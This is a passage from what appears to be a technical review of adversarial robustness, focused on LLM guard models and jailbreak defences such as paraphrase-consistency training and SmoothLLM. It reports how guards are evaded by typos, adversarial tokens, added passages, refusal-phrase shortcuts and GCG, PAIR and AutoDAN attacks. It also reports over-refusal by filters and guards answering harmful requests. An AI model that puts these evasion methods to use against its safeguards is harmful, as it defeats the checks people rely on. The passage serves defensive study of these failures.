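The contradiction disappears when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, which Tramèr and colleagues define as the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different correct label. But pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple can change the pixels by exactly as much, in total, as random noise too faint to notice. An $\varepsilon$ small enough to exclude the pineapple therefore leaves some harmless changes outside the protected radius, where they can still fool the classifier. Raising $\varepsilon$ to cover those changes would require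 the classifier to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which classifiers had become robust to fairly large changes. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

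With changes limited to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the program altered the digit people saw in 21 of 100 images. An ordinary classifier agreed with people on about seven of those 21, and a classifier adversarially trained with the same limit agreed on none. Robustness training can therefore account for only about seven of the second classifier's 21 errors. That is a small number, and the two networks may differ in other ways. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers with limits from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

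One classifier's developers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The classifier agreed with people's labels on only 63% of the program's 100 altered digits and 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it rests on the assumption that a change of that size never turns one digit into another, and people saw a different digit in 88% of the hand-altered images.

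Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST contains centred, tidied digits and almost no images that fall between one digit and another. In such a dataset, crude features can be both predictive and very robust. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, although it would be of little use for recognising handwriting in general. A classifier that relies on such features scores well on the standard test and the standard attacks, and fails only on inputs that neither includes.

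### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail at its own aim. Wong and colleagues wanted to replace the slow multi-step attack in training with the one-step method, and found that robustness sometimes collapsed within a short stretch of training. Accuracy against a strong attack dropped suddenly to 0%, even on the training images, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed high. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Their results on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and a 50-step attack as the test, were:

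| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Same, but with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of length $2\varepsilon$ from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues attribute this to the one-step attack changing each pixel by either nothing or the full $\varepsilon$. The classifier is never trained on changes in between, and can learn to withstand the training attack without becoming robust to anything else. Starting the attack from a random point makes the changes more varied. Training this way took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for the seven-step version.

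Later papers found limits to the random start. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it works mainly because it makes the changes smaller on average, and the one-step attack's linear approximation is more accurate for small changes. With $\varepsilon$ doubled to 16/255, training from a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th but did not prevent it.

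*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a rival explanation: successful one-step training also collapses, but it recovers. In the paper's experiment, a model trained without any random start stayed robust as long as a few batches of training on multi-step attacks followed each collapse.

An ordinary classifier also has almost no accuracy against such strong attacks, so a collapsed classifier is not necessarily worse than one with no robustness training. But a developer who tests only with the training attack will miss the collapse and believe that the classifier is robust. Running a few multi-step attacks on a small batch of training images is enough to detect the collapse and takes little compute.

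Even a strong training attack can backfire when examples are scarce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, studied attacks that remove part of the information about the class, such as a small black square over part of a photograph. They split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{error under attack} \le \text{ordinary error} + \text{susceptibility},$$

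where susceptibility is the share of inputs on which the attack can change the classifier's answer. Adversarial training reduces susceptibility by making the classifier rely less on the feature under attack. In their examples this is the feature that identifies the class, so ordinary error rises. They proved for a simple linear classifier with fewer examples than input dimensions that the rise outweighs the gain, and that error under attack grows steadily with the strength of the attack used in training. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training against small masks also gave a higher error under that same attack than ordinary training did. With more images it helped, as usual.

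### Remedies and their costs

The most successful remedy for the frequency trade-off was training on more varied image changes. AutoAugment, the last row of the CIFAR-10 table, applies a learned mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its contrast and brightness changes so that it would not train on perturbations used in the test, and it still raised accuracy on contrast from 82% to 95%. It did worse than ordinary training on only one of the 15 perturbations, pixelation (71% versus 73%). They caution that AutoAugment still loses robustness at some frequencies.

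Rusak and colleagues combined noise training with images repainted in random styles. Compared with ordinary training, the combination raised accuracy on ImageNet fog from 46% to 57% and on contrast from 39% to 53%, the two categories where noise training had lowered accuracy. Their best method overall trained a second network to produce the most damaging noise. Together with the repainted images, it raised average accuracy to 52.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 74.1%.

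Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added waves of random frequency to AugMix, a method that blends several altered versions of each training image. An attack that added the single most damaging wave to every CIFAR-10 test image produced error rates of 88% in the ordinary classifier, 83% with AugMix alone and 15% with the added waves. The added waves also lowered average error on common perturbations from 10.9% with AugMix alone to 9.9%. However, they reduced accuracy on contrast changes and impulse noise, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they raised error on unaltered images from 24.2% to 24.9%.

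These results count against a waterbed effect in image classifiers, since Soklaski and colleagues' classifier improved across the whole range of frequencies at once.

Training against several kinds of attack at once has been less successful. Rusak and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr and Boneh (2019) that, in a simple classification task, robustness to small changes in every pixel does not carry over to rotations and shifts, or vice versa, so a developer has to train for each kind separately. When Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers against rotations, shifts and pixel changes together, the classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but robustness to large pixel changes became harder to achieve. The classifiers trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary classifier did.

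### Why text is different

All of these methods require a set $\Delta$ of changes that do not change the correct answer. For photographs, allowing only small pixel changes is crude but workable. Text has no agreed equivalent. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters but need opposite answers. A complete rewording of either question can need the same answer as the original even if they share almost no words.

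A better distance measure would be hard to find, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one would amount to solving the whole task. Suppose a measure always placed two harmful requests, or two harmless ones, closer together than a harmful request and a harmless one. A developer could then build a perfect filter by taking one known example of each kind and giving every new request the label of the nearer example.

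The inner step of adversarial training is also harder for text. Words are discrete, so they can't be changed by a tiny amount in the direction of the gradient, as pixels can. Developers who apply adversarial training to language models therefore either search through possible wordings or alter the numbers the model computes from the text. Those who train guard models on paraphrases also need a person or another model to judge which paraphrases keep the meaning.

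The percentages from fog and contrast are therefore weak evidence of how a text filter will behave. The argument about excessive invariance still applies to text, because it doesn't depend on measuring the distance between inputs. If training teaches a filter to treat a harmful request and a harmless one as equivalent, the filter will either miss the harmful one or falsely refuse the harmless one.

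## Training filters to ignore rewording

A filter that depended only on meaning would give a text and its paraphrase the same label. Guard models that anyone can download often give them different labels, so researchers have trained these models on groups of paraphrases until the labels agree. This training makes filters more consistent, but a filter can also become consistent by labelling every version of a harmful text as safe.

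### How often a paraphrase changes the label

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models that score a chatbot's answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the dividing line. In their opening example, a guard scores "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, although both are refusals.

Their main measure is the label flip rate, the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. If $a_{j0}$ is the $j$-th of $N$ answers, $a_{ji}$ are its paraphrases and $\ell$ is the guard's label, then

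$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i \mathbf{1}\big[\ell(a_{ji}) \neq \ell(a_{j0})\big].$$

This takes the worst case within each group of paraphrases and the average across groups, so adding more paraphrases to a test can only raise it. Pinneri and Louizos calculated the rate separately for answers that the guard scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above). The sizes are in billions of weights and the rates in per cent:

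| Guard model | Size | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 (Meta) | 8 | 50.00 | 83.33 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 1 | 75.00 | 76.92 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (IBM) | 8 | 60.00 | 23.55 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 | 35.71 | 48.58 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 | 38.90 | 50.00 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 | 53.12 | 51.35 | 0.49 |

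Rewording mostly changed labels in the dangerous direction, from unsafe to safe. At least a third of confidently unsafe answers had a paraphrase that the guard labelled safe, while fewer than 1% of confidently safe answers had one that it labelled unsafe. The round percentages for the confidently unsafe group, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, suggest that it contained few answers, so the differences between guards for that group may mean little.

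### Typos, disguised words and added documents

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models as input filters on 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded, missed 1% of the harmful prompts in their original form. It missed 20% when each keyword had one typo, of whichever kind was most damaging for that prompt, and about 30% when the keywords were disguised.

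IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of harmful prompts with typos and 7% of those with disguised keywords. However, they also flagged many harmless prompts that contained typos. The worst of the four flagged 3% of the original harmless prompts and 40% to 62% of the misspelt ones, depending on the kind of typo. One way of disguising keywords led all four to flag more than 90% of harmless prompts. The models apparently treat garbled text itself as a sign of danger, so they catch misspelt attacks but also flag harmless prompts from people who type badly.

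The same models caught almost every harmful request when the testers used a published role-play attack, but they also flagged most harmless requests placed in the same story. Bassani and Sanchez then rewrote the story while keeping its logic, and the four models missed between 29% and 98% of the harmful requests. The models had probably learned to recognise the published text. This looks like a leftover failure, since nothing suggests that the rewritten story would have worked less well on a model without that training.

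Adversarial tokens, which a search program chooses to make a particular guard fail, were harder to resist. Bassani and Sanchez report that adding a single token made the 15 models fail 44.5% of the time on average. As far as the developers have disclosed, only the Granite models had trained on such tokens. This training gave some protection against a single token, with the Granite models failing 24% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the other eleven. It gave almost no protection against four tokens, which made every Granite model fail at least 93% of the time.

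A filter's label can also change when text is added to an unchanged request. She et al. attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and compared the labels of five input filters with and without the passages. On average, 10.9% of the labels flipped, and 72% of those flips turned a correct label into a wrong one. Attaching just one passage produced most of the effect.

On harmless queries, about 14% of labels flipped, but only a third of those flips were for the worse. The passages therefore seem to push labels towards "safe", which helps with harmless queries and hurts with harmful ones. The researchers suggest that filters may associate encyclopaedic prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the text becomes complicated. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced flips in three of the five filters, but raised the share of flips for the worse in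 four.

### Training on groups of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos' training method needs no human labels. A small language model first rewrites each answer several ways, and the same model then acts as a judge and discards rewrites that it thinks have changed the meaning. The guard scores the $n$ texts in the group, giving $p_1, \dots, p_n$. A fixed rule turns these scores into one target $\hat p$, and training moves every score towards it by minimising

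$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|.$$

Only a small set of added weights changes, while the original guard stays frozen.

The choice of target determines what the guard learns. The mean and the median are the obvious candidates. Pinneri and Louizos propose a third, which they call skew-aware. It first converts each score to log-odds, $z_i = \ln\big(p_i/(1-p_i)\big)$, and then measures how lopsided the group is from its quartiles:

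$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

If $B$ is clearly positive, a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, and the target is low, such as the 25th percentile. If $B$ is clearly negative, a few score much less safe, and the target is high, such as the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric group, the target is slightly below the median, such as the 40th percentile.

Take an invented harmful answer whose five versions score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.94 and 0.96. The guard catches three of the five. In log-odds the quartiles are −1.39, −0.41 and 2.75, so $B \approx 0.53$ and the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile, 0.20. The second row of the table shows a group that leans the other way:

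| Invented scores | Mean target | Median target | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.94, 0.96 | 0.52 (safe) | 0.40 (unsafe) | 0.20 (unsafe) |
| 0.04, 0.06, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.48 (unsafe) | 0.60 (safe) | 0.80 (safe) |

If training succeeds completely, the guard gives every version in a group the same label, whichever target is used. But in the first group, the mean target makes the guard miss all five versions, including the three it used to catch, while the skew-aware target makes it catch all five.

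In the second group, the skew-aware target is 0.80. If that answer is also harmful, the guard will learn to miss all five versions, whereas the mean would have led it to catch them. The skew-aware rule sets the target near most of the guard's scores, so it works if the guard is usually right about most versions of an answer and reinforces the error if the guard is usually wrong.

The judge that checks the paraphrases is a weak point. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised this to 92%, but the judge then found only 6.5% of the pairs that were close in meaning. When the judge accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning, training teaches the guard to ignore differences in meaning.

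### Consistency by calling everything safe

Pinneri and Louizos trained all six guards with each kind of target. They measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers that people have labelled for safety. The flip rates below are for ambiguous answers, and the accuracy changes are relative to the untrained guard:

| Target | Flips, larger guards | Accuracy, larger guards | Flips, smaller guards | Accuracy, smaller guards |
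|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3% | – | 59.0% | – |
| Mean | 13.8% | −0.71% | 3.2% | −1.29% |
| Median | 30.6% | −0.60% | 12.0% | −1.46% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | +2.75% | 31.7% | +2.36% |

The mean target gave the fewest flips but made the guards less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos attribute this to a steady upward push on the scores. For some guards, no answers still counted as confidently unsafe, so they could not calculate a flip rate for that group. A developer who looked only at flips would have picked the mean target and ended up with a filter that was more consistent partly because it missed harmful answers. However, the fall in accuracy was small, and Pinneri and Louizos did not separately report how many more harmful answers got through.

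With the skew-aware target, flips fell by about 58% on average. Accuracy rose in five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was 1.6 percentage points. This is evidence that making a guard more consistent doesn't have to make it less accurate.

But flip rates are a poor measure of a filter's quality. The smaller ShieldGemma model's flip rate fell the most, from 35.0% to 6.5%, but the model was still wrong on 51% of the BeaverTails answers.

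### Styles the training did not include

The more demanding test used styles absent from the training paraphrases: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. The table gives label flip rates before and after skew-aware training, in per cent:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 58.33 → 37.04 | 84.21 → 74.58 | 6.47 → 10.04 |
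| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.00 → 16.67 | 68.94 → 72.03 | 18.90 → 26.85 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31 → 18.18 | 84.44 → 55.96 | 9.69 → 3.97 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 84.85 → 27.27 | 91.30 → 82.26 | 13.26 → 17.04 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.27 → 16.67 | 88.08 → 78.39 | 49.44 → 30.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55 → 25.00 | 90.70 → 56.34 | 11.52 → 10.18 |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise, and for confidently unsafe answers they do. Flips on these answers, which let harmful content through, fell in all six guards, from 48% to 23% on average. But flips on confidently safe answers rose in three of the six guards, by eight points in Granite Guardian 8B. This is the closest these results come to showing that training moved a failure from one kind of input to another. Training made the guards more consistent on ordinary paraphrases, but it made these three less consistent on confidently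 safe answers written in unusual styles.

The extra flips are false refusals if those answers are harmless, but a flip to "unsafe" is a correction if the answer is harmful and the guard had wrongly rated it safe. The test answers have no human labels, so the flip rates cannot distinguish false refusals from corrections.

Training also changes which answers count as confidently safe, because that depends on the guard's own score, and this can distort flip rates considerably. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which makes a guard's scores less extreme without changing any label. It cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%, only because answers moved from one group to another.

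One of the paper's examples of success shows the risk of false refusals. Before training, LLaMA Guard 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and its supposed paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", 0.90. Training brought the scores closer together, to 0.12 and 0.44. But the sentences differ in meaning, since the second lets authorised people in, and the guard now labels the second unsafe even though it is ordinary security advice.

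### New prompts and memorised benchmarks

A guard that is consistent across paraphrases may still fail to recognise a request unlike any it was trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

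The two sets differ in more than novelty, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. A guard that labels nearly everything safe will therefore do worse on the new set even if it catches harm equally well in both. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
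|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real. LlamaGuard's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in each. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalised well only in that it caught about half the harmful prompts in both sets, and it was right on only 66% of the harmless ones.

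The three guards with the highest public scores averaged about 41% on the new prompts, and the six others that Young compared averaged about 34%. If training on known attacks made guards worse on new ones, the top three should have scored lower than the rest. The gap between public and new scores is better explained by training that helped with familiar prompts and did little for unfamiliar ones, which would make the misses failures that training didn't fix rather than failures it caused.

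One possible reason is that the guards memorised the public benchmark prompts, or close copies of them, during training. Young considers this plausible but unproven. The new prompts are also harder. Most public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while the new ones present the request as business or research, and some are hard to recognise as harmful without knowing who is asking. Testers would need new prompts written in the old, open style to separate these explanations.

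Young also ran five of the guards with seven versions of the surrounding instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, while ShieldGemma-2B's varied by almost 21. Young takes Qwen3Guard's stability as a sign that it understands harm, but it missed about two-thirds of the new harmful prompts, so we evidently can't infer much about how a guard handles new prompts from its stability across instructions.

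Two guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of labelling it. An automatic check for long, conversational outputs put the rate at 13.6% for Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young attributes this to behaviour kept from the chat models the guards were built on, which would make it another leftover failure. A system that reads only the guard's label would never show the text to a user.

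### Learned shortcuts

Some filter failures come from training, when a filter learns a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but not in general. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal is such a shortcut in the training data of several guards that check answers. Dataset builders often get harmless answers to harmful prompts from models that refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training. As a result, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, are labeled "unharmful", as are 99.4% of those in a second set, GR-Train.

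A guard could learn from this that any answer containing a refusal is harmless. To test whether this happens, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal phrase to harmful answers without changing the harmful content. They counted an answer as a failure if the guard had flagged the original but changed its label when at least one of three phrases was added. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal.

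Refusal phrases flipped the verdict of WildGuard-7B, which was trained on WildGuardMix, on 37.7% of harmful answers, compared with 0.7% for the control sentences. Two guards trained on GR-Train failed on 21.7% and 16.0%, compared with about 5% for the controls. Among guards whose training data is secret, the effect was strong in Llama Guard 3 1B (18.1% against 4.6%) and weak in Qwen3Guard-8B (6.0% against 3.9%). Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones of the same family.

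Two Nvidia guards were trained on data with a wider range of safe answers, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help. Refusal phrases flipped these guards' verdicts on only about 5% of answers, close to their control rates. This fits the idea that imbalanced data causes the shortcut. However, the guards also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet trained the same guard on both kinds of data.

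Paraphrase training would probably not stop a guard from treating refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe. A faithful paraphrase of a refusal is still a refusal, so the training data would still pair refusals with the label "safe" and never with harmful content. The training might even extend the shortcut to rarer ways of refusing. To unlearn it, the guard needs examples of responses that contain refusal wording but are harmful and labeled as such.

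Feng and colleagues instead repaired the guards without retraining them. They searched each guard for the internal components that produced the flips and switched them off, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. F1, a score that combines missed harm and false alarms, barely changed, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals. The repair also worked for phrases in positions the search had not used, although one of the GR-Train guards still failed on 11.7%.

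An ablation on WildGuard had the same problem as the mean target. Switching off only individual neurons, and no attention heads, reduced failures from refusal phrases at the start of an answer to zero, but the guard then caught only 30% of harmful answers, down from 67%. The zero failure rate was misleading because a refusal phrase cannot flip the verdict on an answer the guard no longer flags.

Guard models can also rely on shortcuts other than refusal phrases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed prompts to guard models a tenth at a time. Conventional guards, which predict a verdict word, often jumped towards "unsafe" as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared, while the paper's own guard, which works differently, changed its score more gradually. Several of the conventional guards also became much less accurate when the decisive passage came early in a long text.

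*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports a similar problem in defence training for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The training data linked attacks to particular keywords and positions, and the models learned those links. They missed 73% to 86% of attacks that lacked the usual signs, and wrongly rejected 25% to 71% of harmless content. The missed attacks might well have succeeded before the training too, but the training probably caused the false rejections. A single false rejection can disrupt every later step of an agent's task.

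## Adding random noise to prompts and voting on the answers

Unlike paraphrase training, which changes a filter's weights so that it ignores rewording, randomized smoothing leaves the weights unchanged. The system makes several randomly altered copies of each input, runs the model on all of them, and uses the majority answer. (A different technique adds noise to the numbers inside the model.) Smoothing has a strong mathematical guarantee for images, but its guarantees for text are narrower and do not cover harmful requests phrased in ordinary language.

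### The guarantee for images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$, which gives an image the label that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of it:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ gives the same label to a share $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies. Then no change to the image smaller than

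$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the label that $g$ gives. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of the copies get the same label, $R$ is about 0.64.

This is the same expression as Ford and colleagues' distance to the nearest error, with $\mu = 1 - p$. Their formula was exact only for a flat decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that a flat boundary is the worst case for a smoothed classifier, so the distance is guaranteed whatever shape the boundary of $f$ has. The theorem assumes nothing about the attack except its size. In practice, nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the system estimates it from many noisy copies, with a small chance of error.

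More noise allows a larger guaranteed radius but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ was 67% accurate on unaltered images and provably right on 49% of them under any change of size up to 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%, and the classifier was provably right on 12% of images under any change of size up to 3.

### SmoothLLM

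Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted the idea to chatbots. Their defence handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a fraction $q$ of the characters in each, for example by swapping them for other characters.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge, such as a second language model, decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
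4. Take the majority verdict and return one of the answers that agree with it, chosen at random.

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single noisy copy does not produce a jailbreak. The copies receive independent noise, so the number of harmless answers, $H$, follows a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds if at least half of the answers are harmless, and the probability of that is

$$\Pr[H \ge N/2] = \sum_{h \ge N/2} \binom{N}{h}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-h}\,\alpha^{h}.$$

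Turning this into a guarantee requires a value for $\alpha$. An attack known as GCG uses a search program to find a string of apparent nonsense that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Robey and colleagues had noticed that changing a few characters of the string usually breaks the attack. They therefore assume that the string is "$k$-unstable", which means that the attack fails if and only if at least $k$ of the string's characters have changed. Then $\alpha$ is the probability that the random changes alter at least $k$ characters of the string.

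For example, the average attack prompt for one model was 168 characters long, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the characters alters about 16, including about nine in the string. If five changes are enough to break the attack, almost every copy will break it, but if the attack can withstand 16 changes, no copy will break it and the guarantee does not apply.

SmoothLLM offers a much weaker kind of guarantee than the one for images. Its theorem holds only for attacks that noise breaks, and the system cannot determine whether a given prompt is one of those attacks. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for images holds for every change below a certain size, which the system can estimate by sampling.

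Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it does not strictly hold. As the number of changed characters rises, the success rate falls roughly exponentially but levels off above zero. For swapped characters on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

so about 1.3% of attacks would still succeed however many characters changed. They propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. With $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they calculate that about ten copies are enough to stop this kind of attack at least 95% of the time.

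### What voting does to an attack

Suppose the system makes 11 copies, so that an attack needs at least six jailbroken answers to win the vote. If the attack survives the noise in 30% of copies, it wins with probability

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11} \binom{11}{j}\, 0.3^j\, 0.7^{11-j} \approx 0.078.$$

The same sum gives the other rows:

| Chance that the attack survives in one noisy copy | Chance that it wins the vote |
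|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 99.97% |

Voting suppresses attacks that noise usually breaks and favours those that it usually doesn't. More copies make both effects stronger.

The table compares the vote with a single noisy copy, not with an undefended model. An attack that always works on the undefended model and works on 70% of noisy copies will get past the vote 92% of the time. That is slightly better than no defence but worse than one noisy copy without a vote. The defence does worse than no defence only if the noise itself makes the model more compliant. If a model always refuses the original request but answers 70% of noisy copies, voting makes it answer 92% of the time, so the defence would have moved the failure to a request the undefended model refuses.

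An average can hide these effects. Suppose half of a set of attacks survive in 30% of noisy copies and the other half in 70%. The average success rate is 50% for both a single noisy copy and the vote, even though voting makes the first half of the attacks much less likely to work and the second half much more likely.

The same problem affects Kumarappan and Mehrotra's $\varepsilon$, which they estimate from success rates averaged over many attacks. If every attack survives in 5% of copies, an 11-copy vote lets through fewer than one attack in 100,000. If 5% of attacks survive in every copy and the rest in none, the average is the same, but the vote lets through 5% of attacks. The floor in their curve could come from either kind of attack, and the vote helps only against attacks that survive in a small share of copies.

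An attacker can also resubmit the same prompt and get fresh noise. An attack with an 8% chance of winning each vote has a 56% chance of winning at least one of ten votes. Without voting, a 30% chance of success per noisy copy becomes 97% over ten tries. Voting therefore still helps here, but the single-try figure overstates the protection.

### The results of 2023 and 2024

In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2 when it used more than six copies of the prompt and swapped characters in them. With only two copies, the rates fell to 14% and 3%. An adaptive attack they built against an approximation of SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary attack.

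SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request in readable English until the target complies. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues report a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5, but *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping group, found that swapping characters lowered the rate only from 92% to 60%.

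Noise also makes it harder for the model to understand harmless prompts. With only 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. At higher noise levels, the models sometimes replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak. Using $N$ copies also takes $N$ times as much compute for every prompt, including those from ordinary users, though this is little compared with the roughly 256,000 queries GCG uses to find one string.

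### Paraphrasing instead of garbling

Ji and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by rewriting the prompt in ways that keep its meaning, instead of changing random characters. The model itself paraphrases, summarises or translates the prompt, or makes one of four other changes, and the system votes on the answers as before. In the most elaborate version, a small network chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt.

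The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded on Vicuna. AutoDAN is a program that gradually refines handwritten jailbreaks. Attacks in the "adaptive" columns ran directly against the defended model, while those in the other attack columns were prepared against the undefended one. The last column measures ordinary usefulness as the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to an older model's.

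| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 90 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 0 | 46 | 56 | 48 | 56 | 58.7 |
| Paraphrases | 12 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 66 | 76.0 |
| Summaries | 4 | 28 | 28 | 38 | 46 | 63.1 |
| Rewrites chosen for each prompt | 2 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 84.4 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 28 | 60 | 62.8 |

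Using a network to choose the rewrite for each prompt kept most of the model's usefulness, largely because the network learned to summarise suspicious prompts and make only small corrections to harmless ones. But it had trained on GCG and PAIR attacks, so its results against those two somewhat overstate its robustness. Plain paraphrasing did little against the adaptive version of PAIR, which still succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 76% without a defence. This is to be expected if the attack lies in the prompt's meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps. Ji and colleagues offer no certificate for any of these rewrites.

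### Certificates for deleted text

The last row of the table covers erase-and-check, a method from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens, and runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system blocks the prompt.

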